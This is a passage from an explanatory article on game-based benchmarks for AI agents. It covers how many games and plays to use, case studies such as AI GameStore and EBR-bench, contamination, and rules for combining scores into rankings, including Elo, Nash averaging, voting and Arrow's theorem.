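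Breadth also helps much less when comparing two agents on the same games than when estimating one agent's level, because a hard game lowers both agents' scores. Its benefit then depends on how much the gap between the agents varies from game to game. If that gap has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average difference is 5.3 points with five games and 3.2 with 50.

### The cost of adding a game

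New games are not free. Someone has to find or build each one, check its scoring and usually recruit people for a baseline. If a game costs b to prepare and each play costs c, the total cost is G(b + nc). For a fixed total, the smallest standard error of the suite average comes from

n = (σ_play / σ_game) × √(b / c)

With the standard deviations above, each game is worth playing about seven times if adding a game takes 100 times the resources of one play, and only once if it takes the same resources as one play.

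AI GameStore games take about 30 minutes each to prepare, according to Ying and colleagues. If that time costs $15 and one play by a model costs $1, the best number of plays per game is between two and three for a single model. It is about one per model when seven models share the games, as in their study. Ying and colleagues used three plays, which by this formula gives a standard error about 14% larger than spending the same money on more games with one play each. But with only one play per game, they could not have measured how much scores vary by luck from one play to the next.

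Human baselines widen the cost gap between short and long games. The 106 people who played for AI GameStore each spent two minutes on each of ten games, for a total of about 35 hours of play and about 11 people per game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test with a single board game, in which one participant could spend up to 60 hours at $30 an hour.

### AI GameStore: 100 games for two minutes each

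Ying and colleagues started with about 7,500 chart entries from the Apple App Store in 15 countries and 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then rated how well each game would convert to the suite's format, which required a game to be playable within a few minutes, have a numerical score and need no specialised knowledge, such as the rules of poker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a version of each selected game. A person then played it and described problems for the model to fix, over an average of 4.7 rounds.

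The February 2026 study tested seven models. The best scored about 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply, so it isn't the score in a typical game. In 30% to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. In most of the others they scored between 10% and 30%, and they beat the median person in a few easy games.

Ying and colleagues released ten of the games and kept 90 private. They also report scores for the ten public games alone, so readers can check how much the other 90 add. The table gives scores as a percentage of the human median, with 95% intervals.

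| Model | 10 public games | All 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.7 (2.7 to 16.2) | 8.3 (5.9 to 11.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.9 (2.1 to 16.9) | 7.7 (5.5 to 10.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0 (4.1 to 18.9) | 7.5 (5.4 to 10.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3 (2.3 to 14.1) | 7.1 (5.1 to 9.7) |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.0 (1.7 to 13.9) | 6.1 (4.4 to 8.4) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.7 (2.2 to 9.1) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.8) |
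| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.5 (1.2 to 6.0) | 4.7 (3.4 to 6.4) |

The variance formula predicts that ten times as many games should make the intervals about 3.2 times narrower. On a logarithmic scale, which suits a geometric mean, they are between 2.3 and 3.3 times narrower. The leader also changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.2, but neither lead is convincing, because the differences among the top six models are not statistically significant even with 100 games. The suite does give a fairly precise estimate of how far these models were from people.

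The formula accounts only for chance in a random selection. If the selection leans towards one kind of game, adding more games chosen in the same way won't correct it. Ying and colleagues call the public set a faithful proxy for the full suite, and the average scores are similar. But the public games require more planning, with an average rating of 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.95 for the full suite. A difference that large is very unlikely in ten games picked at random.

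The full suite is also uneven in the skills it tests, partly because the filter removed games that need long play. By Ying and colleagues' ratings, 39 of the 100 games depend mainly on timing and coordination, 17 on interpreting the picture and six on physical reasoning. Only four depend mainly on planning, three on working out hidden rules, one on social reasoning and none on memory. The other 30 have no single dominant requirement. The choice of game therefore adds as much uncertainty to a result for social reasoning as it does to a single-game benchmark.

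The models in the main test date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The newest model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, played the ten public games through the coding agent Claude Code. It scored 12.5%, about twice Opus 4.5's 5.9%, and used about 60% more tokens. Both the model and the software changed, so it is unclear which raised the score.

### EBR-bench: one board game played repeatedly

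Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers because few people know it and it needs little spatial reasoning. The player explores a wilderness by playing cards. The benchmark covers part of the game, in which the player can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through that part once. The agent receives the rules and can keep notes. Only its last playthroughs count toward its final score, so it can experiment in the earlier ones.

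In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that models' scores stayed roughly flat over up to 30 playthroughs. An experienced player completed 20 objectives, far more than any of the models. Newer models did better than older ones, but only because they started with higher scores.

Because Epoch AI studied one game closely, it could trace the low scores to particular mistakes. Hazards in Earthborne Rangers cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way and gets about 15 rounds per day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds. That is closer to random play, which loses 3.5 cards per round and gets about five rounds. The models also tried few kinds of deck, even though Epoch AI estimates the strongest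 deck can score twice as much as the weakest. A two-minute test might have recorded a similar low score without revealing either problem.

To test whether the models did badly because they took poor notes, Epoch AI also gave them a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for something close to an answer key. On 27 July it replaced the guide with one that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, and the models improved more. The original test had therefore understated how much the models could gain from good advice.

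The evidence that scores stayed flat was also weaker than 30 playthroughs would suggest. The variance formula treats playthroughs as independent, but an agent that keeps notes carries information from one to the next. Each series of playthroughs therefore counts as one observation of learning, and Epoch AI originally ran only one to three series per model. It raised the number to at least ten in July, and later reduced it to five in its larger experiments to pay for other tests.

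Since July, Epoch AI has measured learning by comparing two groups of runs:

learning gain = best of two scored playthroughs after eight practice ones − best of two with no practice

Taking the better of two results favours lucky scores, but it does so on both sides of the subtraction, so much of the effect cancels out. At the time of an outside audit in late July, the gains were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. More recently, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The July result therefore applied to the models of the time, and the best models can now learn this game from practice.

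The comparison with people is inexact, partly because Epoch AI can give a model a fresh start with no practice but can't do this with a person who has already learned the game. It measured people's learning by subtracting their best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the final two. People knew that the first playthroughs wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would inflate the measured gain. Epoch AI reviewed records of their play and found no sign that anyone had treated the early games as throwaways.

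Scores on a single game also depend on details of the setup. Models summarise their conversation when it grows too long, and Epoch AI tried two limits on its length. With the shorter limit, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower, while GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher, a gain of almost three objectives and about as much as it could have gained from the original strategy guide. The auditors, Generality Labs, argued that the benchmark made learning unnecessarily hard, for example by not warning agents before a summary. Epoch AI kept this feature because it considers coping with summaries part of the ability it wants to measure.

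One unusually strong card caused a bigger problem because it let the player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. GPT-6 Astra exploited the card to get a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI page listing that researcher's reports. Epoch AI banned the card in September, after checking that the ban made no significant difference to several other models.

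The ban makes the benchmark a better test of ordinary tactics, but it also removes a card that the best human player used. The benchmark was built to detect agents that discover powerful strategies through practice, and the ban prevents them from using one. In a suite of 100 games, the ban would hardly have mattered, because an exploit that raised the score in one game from 50 to 100 would add only half a point to the average.

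### What short and long tests miss

A short test can't show whether an agent will keep making progress for hours. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that started with nothing in a new Minecraft world and had to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

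A two-minute test would have ended before the agents made their first stone tools, which took six minutes. Even a 12-hour test would have ended before they found the stronghold that leads to the dragon. They reached the dragon's world after 13 hours and 33 minutes and took another 13 hours and 41 minutes to win. Any shorter test would have had to rely on partial credit, and would not have shown whether the agents could recover from hundreds of deaths and finish.

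However, this was one run in one world on Easy difficulty. It proves that the team can win but gives little evidence of how often. Even a team that wins only one run in five could have won this one. Repeating the 27-hour run 20 times would give a much better estimate but would take more than 500 hours of play by four agents.

Short tests can also miss an agent's occasional successes. An agent that makes real progress in one play out of ten has a 73% chance of making none in three plays, but only a 12% chance of making none in 20. This could explain some of the almost-zero scores that AI GameStore reports.

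A long test of one game can't detect abilities that the game doesn't require. A random sample of many games can also miss a rare ability. If one game in 100 requires it, a sample of ten games will include no such game about 90% of the time, and a sample of 100 will include none about 37% of the time. Even if the sample includes one, failing it has little effect on the average score. Researchers who care about a rare ability therefore need to choose several games that require it rather than rely on a larger random sample.

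Some researchers test several games at length. EdgeBench, a set of 134 tasks from Doubao (2026), ByteDance's AI brand, includes eight games and simulators, among them NetHack and a transport business simulation. Proficient people typically spend tens of hours mastering these games. Each run is different, so agents can't just repeat a sequence of moves and have to improve their strategies over many episodes. Eight games are a small sample for estimating general capability, but researchers can use them to check whether an agent that learns from practice in one complex game also does so in another.

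If a common factor explained nearly all the differences between agents, even a small suite would rank them well, and the choice between the two designs would matter less. AI GameStore's ranking of its seven models does correlate strongly (0.94) with a general index of AI capability. But that ranking is based on two minutes of play, so it doesn't show how much each model would learn in 20 hours.

### Familiarity and fresh games

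Under either design, an agent may score well because it met a game in training rather than because of its ability. Playing each game more times doesn't reduce this advantage, and adding games reduces it only if most of them are unfamiliar.

AI GameStore's rebuilt games have new layouts, controls and levels, so knowing the original doesn't give an agent the solution, though general strategies can still carry over. In a check of the ten public games, 25 people rated each game's mechanics as very similar to the original's, with an average score of 86 out of 100. This is good evidence that the games are faithful, but it also means advice about the originals may still be useful. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark can rule out such transfer.

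Changing the rules makes a game less familiar. Ying and colleagues asked two students to invent new versions of 30 of the games. In one original, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform. In the new version, the cat chases the mouse but sees only what is in its line of sight, so the player has to think about what the cat can see. The main test didn't include these new versions. Running the same models on the original and new versions would help show how much the models rely on familiar rules, as long as people also played both to measure the difference in difficulty.

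Keeping 90 games private also helps reveal whether developers have trained on the ten public ones, since such training should raise public scores faster than private scores. But with only ten public games, the average is imprecise, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 2.7% to 16.2%. Comparing each game's score with earlier models' scores on the same game would work better, because it removes much of the effect of some games being harder than others.

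EBR-bench relies on its game being obscure, which may not last. Epoch AI expects that focused training could improve scores on this game and similar ones. If a developer did train on it, that would affect the whole benchmark, whereas AI GameStore could replace a compromised game with about half an hour of work.

Testers can check results from an old game against a new release. Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark uses Slay the Spire, a computer card game nearly a decade old, and its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the original's base difficulty, 17% at the original's hardest, and 35% at the sequel's hardest.

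The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the rise from 17% to 35% doesn't mean that Astra plays the new game better. Comparing it with top human players roughly adjusts for this. They win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest setting of the original and about 95% in the sequel, so Astra's win rate was about a fifth of theirs in the old game and more than a third in the new one. If its success came mainly from knowing the original, we would expect its relative performance to fall in the sequel, but it rose. Many ideas from the first game still apply in the second, however, so the sequel is only a partial test of play in an unfamiliar game.

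### Choosing the next game during the test

Researchers don't have to divide their whole budget in advance. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) study methods that can use the results so far to decide what to test next. Each round has four steps:

1. The method chooses a game and two agents.
2. Both agents play the game.
3. The method uses their scores to update its ranking of all the agents.
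4. The researchers compare that ranking with the correct one.

The fourth step is possible only in an experiment in which the researchers already know, or have defined, the correct ranking. They measure error by counting pairs of agents in the wrong order. With eight agents there are 28 pairs, so one reversed pair gives an error of 1/28, or 0.036. A researcher who cares only about the best k of m agents can use

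error = α × (share of the true top k missing) + (1 − α) × (share of pairs among them in the wrong order)

where α = (m − k)/(m − 1). For the top three of eight agents, α is about 0.71, so most of the weight goes to finding the right three. Lanctot and colleagues average the error over all rounds, which rewards methods that find a good ranking early.

The researchers tested the methods on published results for eight players in 57 Atari games. The players included a human expert, a random player and several reinforcement-learning programs. The researchers simulated new scores instead of having the players play again, drawing each score at random from a normal distribution with the published average and spread. They treated the ranking that disagreed least with the rankings in the 57 games as correct. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds for six of the methods.

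| Method | How it chooses games | How it ranks agents | Error, top three | Error, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | At random | Fits ratings that contradict as few head-to-head results as possible | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Elo | At random | Fits ratings to wins and losses, as in chess | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Proportional Representation | Mostly from a smaller set that represents the rest | Lets each game vote on the order | 0.045 | 0.014 |
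| Ranked Pairs | At random | Lets each game vote on the order | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| Nash averaging, online version | Favours games where the agents score badly | Averages scores over those games | 0.241 | 0.106 |
| Uniform averaging | At random | Averages all scores | 0.242 | 0.260 |

Most of the methods choose games at random, including the two most accurate in the table. The advantage of those two therefore comes from how they turn results into a ranking. The fairest test of deliberate game selection is to compare Proportional Representation with this version of Ranked Pairs, because both apply the same voting rule to each game's estimated ranking. Selecting games deliberately reduced the error by about 6% for the top three and 8% for all eight. Switching from Ranked Pairs to Soft Condorcet Optimization, with games still chosen at random, reduced it by 61% and 45%.

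The definition of the correct ranking probably favours Soft Condorcet Optimization, which is also designed to minimise disagreements about order. It puts averaging at a disadvantage, because an average depends on the margin of each win, while the correct ranking depends only on who wins. More plays won't remove errors caused by this difference.

The choice of games can matter more when the games rank agents very differently. In simulated data with eight agents and 50 tasks, Proportional Representation had the lowest error when the tasks' rankings varied a lot, at 0.037 for the top three compared with 0.049 for uniform averaging. When the rankings were more alike, uniform averaging did better, at 0.003 compared with 0.009. A researcher may not know which case applies until they have tested many games.

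The Atari data also show the risk of relying on one game. In 15 of the 57 games, at least eight of the 28 pairs of agents were in a different order from the overall ranking. A researcher choosing one game at random would have had about a one-in-four chance of getting one of these, and playing it more times would not have corrected the result.

Active evaluation is harder to use with language-model agents in long games. Ten thousand rounds require 20,000 plays, while AI GameStore's main test used 2,100. The method also treats each play as a separate sample, so it would have to treat a whole series of playthroughs as one sample to measure learning. It could still save money in a suite of short games by running extra plays for pairs of agents whose relative ranking is still uncertain. Lanctot and colleagues leave most such adaptive strategies to future work.

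## How scores from many games become one ranking

Researchers need a rule for combining the scores from every game, and different rules can rank the same agents differently. The median scores of Llama3.3-70B under the four prompting strategies in SmartPlay are a good test case. As before, Oracle and Planner each include Reflection.

### Two ways to add up the same scores

Adding each strategy's medians over the four games gives Oracle 75.0 points, Planner 70.0, Reflection 69.7 and Base 66.0. This total counts every point equally, although a point is one good choice out of 50 in Rock Paper Scissors, a third of the disks in Hanoi, and the reward for complete success in Messenger. The strategies differ by up to 7.8 points in Rock Paper Scissors, 4 in the bandit, 1.4 in Messenger and 1 in Hanoi, so Rock Paper Scissors has the most influence on the total. Base beats Planner in the other three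 games by a combined 3.8 points but ranks below it because it loses 7.8 in Rock Paper Scissors.

One remedy is to rescale each game so that the worst strategy gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

| Strategy | Bandit | Rock Paper Scissors | Hanoi | Messenger | Average | Raw total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 75.0 |
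| Base | 0.43 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 66.0 |
| Reflection | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 69.7 |
| Planner | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 70.0 |

Base rises from last to second and Planner falls from second to last. Every game now has the same spread, so Planner's win in Rock Paper Scissors can no longer make up for coming last or joint last in the other three.

Rescaling this way has two drawbacks. It stretches trivial differences as much as large ones, so a game in which every agent scored between 50.0 and 50.1 would count as much as any other. The ranking also depends on which agents are compared. If Planner is removed, Reflection averages 0.42 and Base 0.33, so Reflection overtakes Base even though their raw scores are unchanged. Planner's −1 in Messenger had widened the scale, which put Base's 0.10 close to Reflection's 0.40. Without Planner, the lowest score in Messenger is 0, and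 Base's rescaled score there drops from 0.79 to 0.25.

### Human baselines

A fixed baseline avoids this problem because adding or removing an agent doesn't change the scale. If 0 is the lowest possible score in each game and 1 is the average score of SmartPlay's three experienced players, Oracle averages 0.70, Base 0.66, Reflection 0.64 and Planner 0.48.

The ranking also depends on the choice of zero point. In Messenger, this could reasonably be either −1, the lowest score, or 0, the score of an agent that touches nothing. With 0 as the zero point instead of −1, Reflection averages 0.57 and Base 0.55, so they swap places again.

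An average of human-normalised scores can also hide poor results in most games. An agent that scores ten times as much as a person in one game and a tenth as much in nine others would average 109%, which looks better than human.

### The geometric mean and its floor

The geometric mean is much less sensitive to one very high score. It multiplies the scores from G games and takes the Gth root, which would give the lopsided agent 16%. Doubling a score always has the same effect, whether from 2% to 4% or from 50% to 100%. Changing the human baseline in one game multiplies every agent's result by the same factor, so it can't change their order.

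A single zero, however, makes the whole product zero. For AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues therefore limit each score before taking the geometric mean:

game score = 100 × agent's score / human median, raised to 1 if lower and cut to 10,000 if higher

The floor of 1 matters a great deal because the models scored below it in so many games. In an invented example with 100 games, agent A scores 20% of the human median in 65 games and agent B scores 10% in 80 games, and both score zero in the rest.

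| Floor | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 2.5% |

A lower floor penalises complete failure more heavily, which favours the agent that fails in fewer games. Game results can't determine which floor is right. The floor also hides early progress, since an agent that improves from 0 to 0.9% of the human median gets no credit.

The median game score needs no floor as long as an agent makes some progress in most games. Ying and colleagues also report medians, which reverse the order of two neighbouring pairs of models, one of them Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the differences are well within the margins of error. It is also unclear which games the medians cover, because the table is labelled as covering all 100 games but its geometric means match those for the ten public ones.

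### Elo ratings

Elo, the rating system from chess, avoids the problem of units by using only wins and losses. It uses the same model as GameBench's ratings but on a different scale, so the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Researchers can apply Elo to a suite by treating each game as a set of matches, one between each pair of agents, in which the agent with the higher score wins.

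*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle at values where each player's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If every pair meets equally often, Elo therefore ranks players by the share of matches they win. With ties counted as half a win, that share is 71% for Oracle, 54% for Base, 46% for Reflection and 29% for Planner.

Elo rates each player's skill with a single number, so it fails when players beat each other in a circle. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings wrongly predicted that the second version would usually beat the first and that the first would usually beat Zen.

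Near-copies of an agent also distort the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each agent, Elo would predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because close matches against B make up most of the data. Suites that test many versions of one model family could have the same problem.

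### Nash averaging

Redundant games also distort averages. If a suite has ten versions of the same block-pushing puzzle, an average counts that skill ten times. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to correct for this automatically. It uses a hypothetical contest in which one player chooses an agent and tries to get a high score, while an opponent chooses a game and tries to keep the score low. Both may choose at random, and at a Nash equilibrium neither can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The opponent's equilibrium probabilities become the weights for averaging each agent's scores. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. Adding a copy of a game doesn't change the agents' results, because it gives the opponent no new option.

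With the four strategies' rescaled scores, the weights are 74% for Messenger, 20% for Hanoi, 6% for Rock Paper Scissors and none for the bandit. Oracle, Base and Reflection tie at 0.78, and Planner gets 0.06. The opponent mostly picks Messenger because it is Oracle's weakest game, and picks Hanoi and Rock Paper Scissors just often enough to stop Base or Reflection from scoring higher than Oracle. The longer strategies' scores also varied most between runs in Messenger, so the method can put most of the weight on the least reliable results.

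Lanctot and colleagues found that Nash averaging discarded most of the data on real suites too. For eight learning programs in 54 Atari games, it gave weight to only four games and left four programs tied for first. When they added a human player and a random one, it again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language-model agents, GPT-4 came first in seven tasks, but Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on the eighth, online shopping, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

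Their most extreme case comes from a comparison of prompts, though the tasks were not games. A language model summarized descriptions of made-up tourist destinations under seven instructions, such as to keep only the most important information or to use complex and impressive language. Each of the five tasks had three texts, with three questions about each. A summary scored one point for each question it answered, minus a small penalty for length. The instruction "The assistant uses simple words" beat each of the other six on a majority of tasks. Nash averaging used only two of the tasks and ranked this instruction last, although the paper's printed ranking omits one of the seven instructions.

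The simple-words prompt was in the top two on four of the five tasks, so it must have been in the top two on at least one of the two tasks that Nash averaging used. A bad result on the other must have put it in last place. That is a poor reason to reject a prompt, unless failure on that task would be especially serious. But the evidence that this prompt was the best is also weak. The scores were close, and even if the seven prompts were ranked at random on each of the five tasks, one prompt would still beat all the others more than half the time.

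### Treating games as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each game as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. This needs no rescaling between games. Several common rules could be used:

- **Plurality** counts how often each agent comes first.
- **Approval** counts how often each agent finishes in the top few places.
- **Borda** gives an agent a point for every agent it beats in each game.
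- **Copeland** compares agents two at a time and counts how many rivals each one beats in a majority of games.

An agent that beats every rival in head-to-head comparisons is a Condorcet winner. Of the four strategies, Oracle is the Condorcet winner, and Planner loses to the other three. Base and Reflection tie at two games each.

Lanctot and colleagues tried nine voting rules on the Atari data. All nine ranked Rainbow first among the eight programs, and only A3C changed its position relative to the other programs. The rules disagreed much more about the human player. People came first in 19 of the 54 games, more than any program, so plurality ranked them first of ten. But they finished outside the top three in 31 games, and Copeland ranked them seventh. Nash averaging had them tied for first. Balduzzi and colleagues had found the same tie and took it as a sign that programs had not yet surpassed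 people at Atari. Whether the programs ranked above people therefore depended on whether being best at some games counted for more than being good at most of them.

No rule has every desirable property. An agent that wins on each half of a suite should presumably win on the whole suite, and Borda guarantees this. A deterministic rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner can't guarantee it. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which satisfy both requirements by giving agents probabilities instead of always naming one winner. This method chooses a Condorcet winner with certainty if there is one, and otherwise can divide the probability among agents that beat each other in a circle.

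A ranking rule can be tested by how well it predicts new results. Lanctot and colleagues did this with about 31,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, holding back 3,000 games at a time. Copeland and approval voting predicted the order of finish better than Elo, and Borda did worse. The average player had played only about four games, so the result may not hold for suites in which every agent plays every game.

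The main drawback of voting is that it ignores the size of a win. Base beat Reflection by 0.2 points in the bandit and lost to it by 4.6 in Rock Paper Scissors, but each game counts as one vote. A difference due to luck can therefore cancel out a real one. But voting can handle missing results, as *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) does for language benchmarks. For BALROG, this would mean leaving Gemini out of the TextWorld vote rather than counting its blocked replies as a zero.

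### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty goes beyond any particular voting rule. Suppose that at least two games each rank at least three agents. No rule for combining those rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- It produces a consistent overall order, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
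- If every game ranks A above B, so does the overall order.
- No single game always decides the overall order.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the games rank A against B, and not on any other agent.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language models answering exam questions in formal logic. The voters are three measures of performance, but three games could produce the same pattern.

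| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Majority comparisons therefore form a cycle, which breaks the second condition. Averaging each model's ranks always gives a consistent order but breaks the last condition. In another exam subject, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects and cycles in 51.

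Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that the theorem's last condition rules out using the size of a difference between scores. An average of human-normalised scores does use the size of differences, and the order of two agents then never depends on a third. But the average assumes that gaining 10% of the human score is worth the same in every game, a judgement that the scores cannot confirm.

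### Diversity and stability

Disagreement between games makes a ranking fragile. If every game put the agents in the same order, any sensible voting rule would return that order, and adding a weak agent would change nothing. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this on seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. Social Foundations of Computation, the research group behind the work, defines diversity as how much the tasks disagree about the order of models, and sensitivity as how much irrelevant changes affect the result. Its software package, *BenchBench* (2024), lists adding weak models as one such change. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, and the overall rankings of existing benchmarks were highly unstable.

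The four strategies fit this pattern. Base and Reflection split the games evenly, so removing Planner was enough to reverse their order. Oracle beats each of the others in more games than it loses, and it stays first when Planner is removed. Instability is not a good reason to make a suite less diverse, though. A suite of 50 near-identical puzzles would give a very stable ranking, but only for one kind of puzzle. The ranking from a diverse suite may be unstable because no overall order describes the agents well.

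Gordienko and colleagues studied when majority comparisons can give a consistent order after all. They drop Arrow's first condition, since real rankings often have a structure that rules out some combinations. They describe three such structures, given here with games as the voters:

- **Single-peaked:** researchers can line up the agents, say from cautious to bold, so that each game has a favourite point on the line and ranks agents lower the further they are from it in either direction.
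- **Group-separable:** in any set of three or more agents, some group is always together at the top or the bottom. It may be at the top in one game and at the bottom in another.
- **Nearly unanimous:** any two games disagree about the order of at most one pair of agents.

Each structure prevents circles and satisfies Arrow's other conditions, although the first two results require an odd number of games. If the ties in Hanoi are broken suitably, the four strategies are group-separable, because Planner is first or last in every game and Oracle is always first or last among the other three. The number of games is even, so the comparison of Base and Reflection can still end in a tie.

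The researchers tested these conditions on up to 23 language models in 57 exam subjects, using many small groups of models and measures. Majority comparisons gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The rate was higher when the measures were more alike. It was 100% with three measures of accuracy, and 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Majority comparisons therefore avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem most reliably when the measures largely agree, which is when the choice of rule matters least. On OpenML, another collection of benchmarks, only four of 80 datasets met any of the three conditions.

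A ranking may still be possible when the conditions fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary. On 40 of the 80 OpenML datasets, majority comparisons gave a consistent order anyway. On 21 more, one model still beat every other. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, which produced a shortlist in 18 cases. A game suite could likewise report a few leading agents without ranking them against each other.

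### What to report besides the ranking

The most useful addition to a ranking is a table of the raw scores, baselines and number of plays for each game. Readers can then combine the scores by another rule, or drop a game they consider broken. The alternative rankings of the four strategies above are possible only because Wong and colleagues published the scores for each game.

A suite's documentation should also list its weights, including any that result from the rule for combining scores. Adding raw scores gives more weight to games with a wide spread of scores, and Nash averaging can give a game zero weight. Readers may have good reasons to want different weights. Lanctot and colleagues recalculated a ranking of language models for a user who cares most about avoiding toxic, unfair or biased output, by counting the votes on those criteria three to five times. The original winner, text-davinci-002,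 lost first place, and YaLM won under seven of the nine voting rules.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) notes that researchers rarely measure the uncertainty in scores, although it determines whether a difference between them is meaningful. An error bar on each average helps, but readers of a ranking also need to know how easily the order could change. Gordienko and colleagues estimated this by repeatedly resampling the exam questions and recalculating the order. Where there had been a consistent order, the same model won in 87% of samples on average, but the whole order stayed the same in only 76%. Researchers could resample the plays in a game suite to estimate the effect of luck, and the games to estimate the effect of which ones were chosen.

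Oracle comes first or ties for first among the four strategies under every rule applied here, but a single run could change the ranking. If one of Planner's two losing runs in Messenger had scored 1, Planner's human-normalised average would have risen from 0.48 to 0.73, moving it from last place to first.
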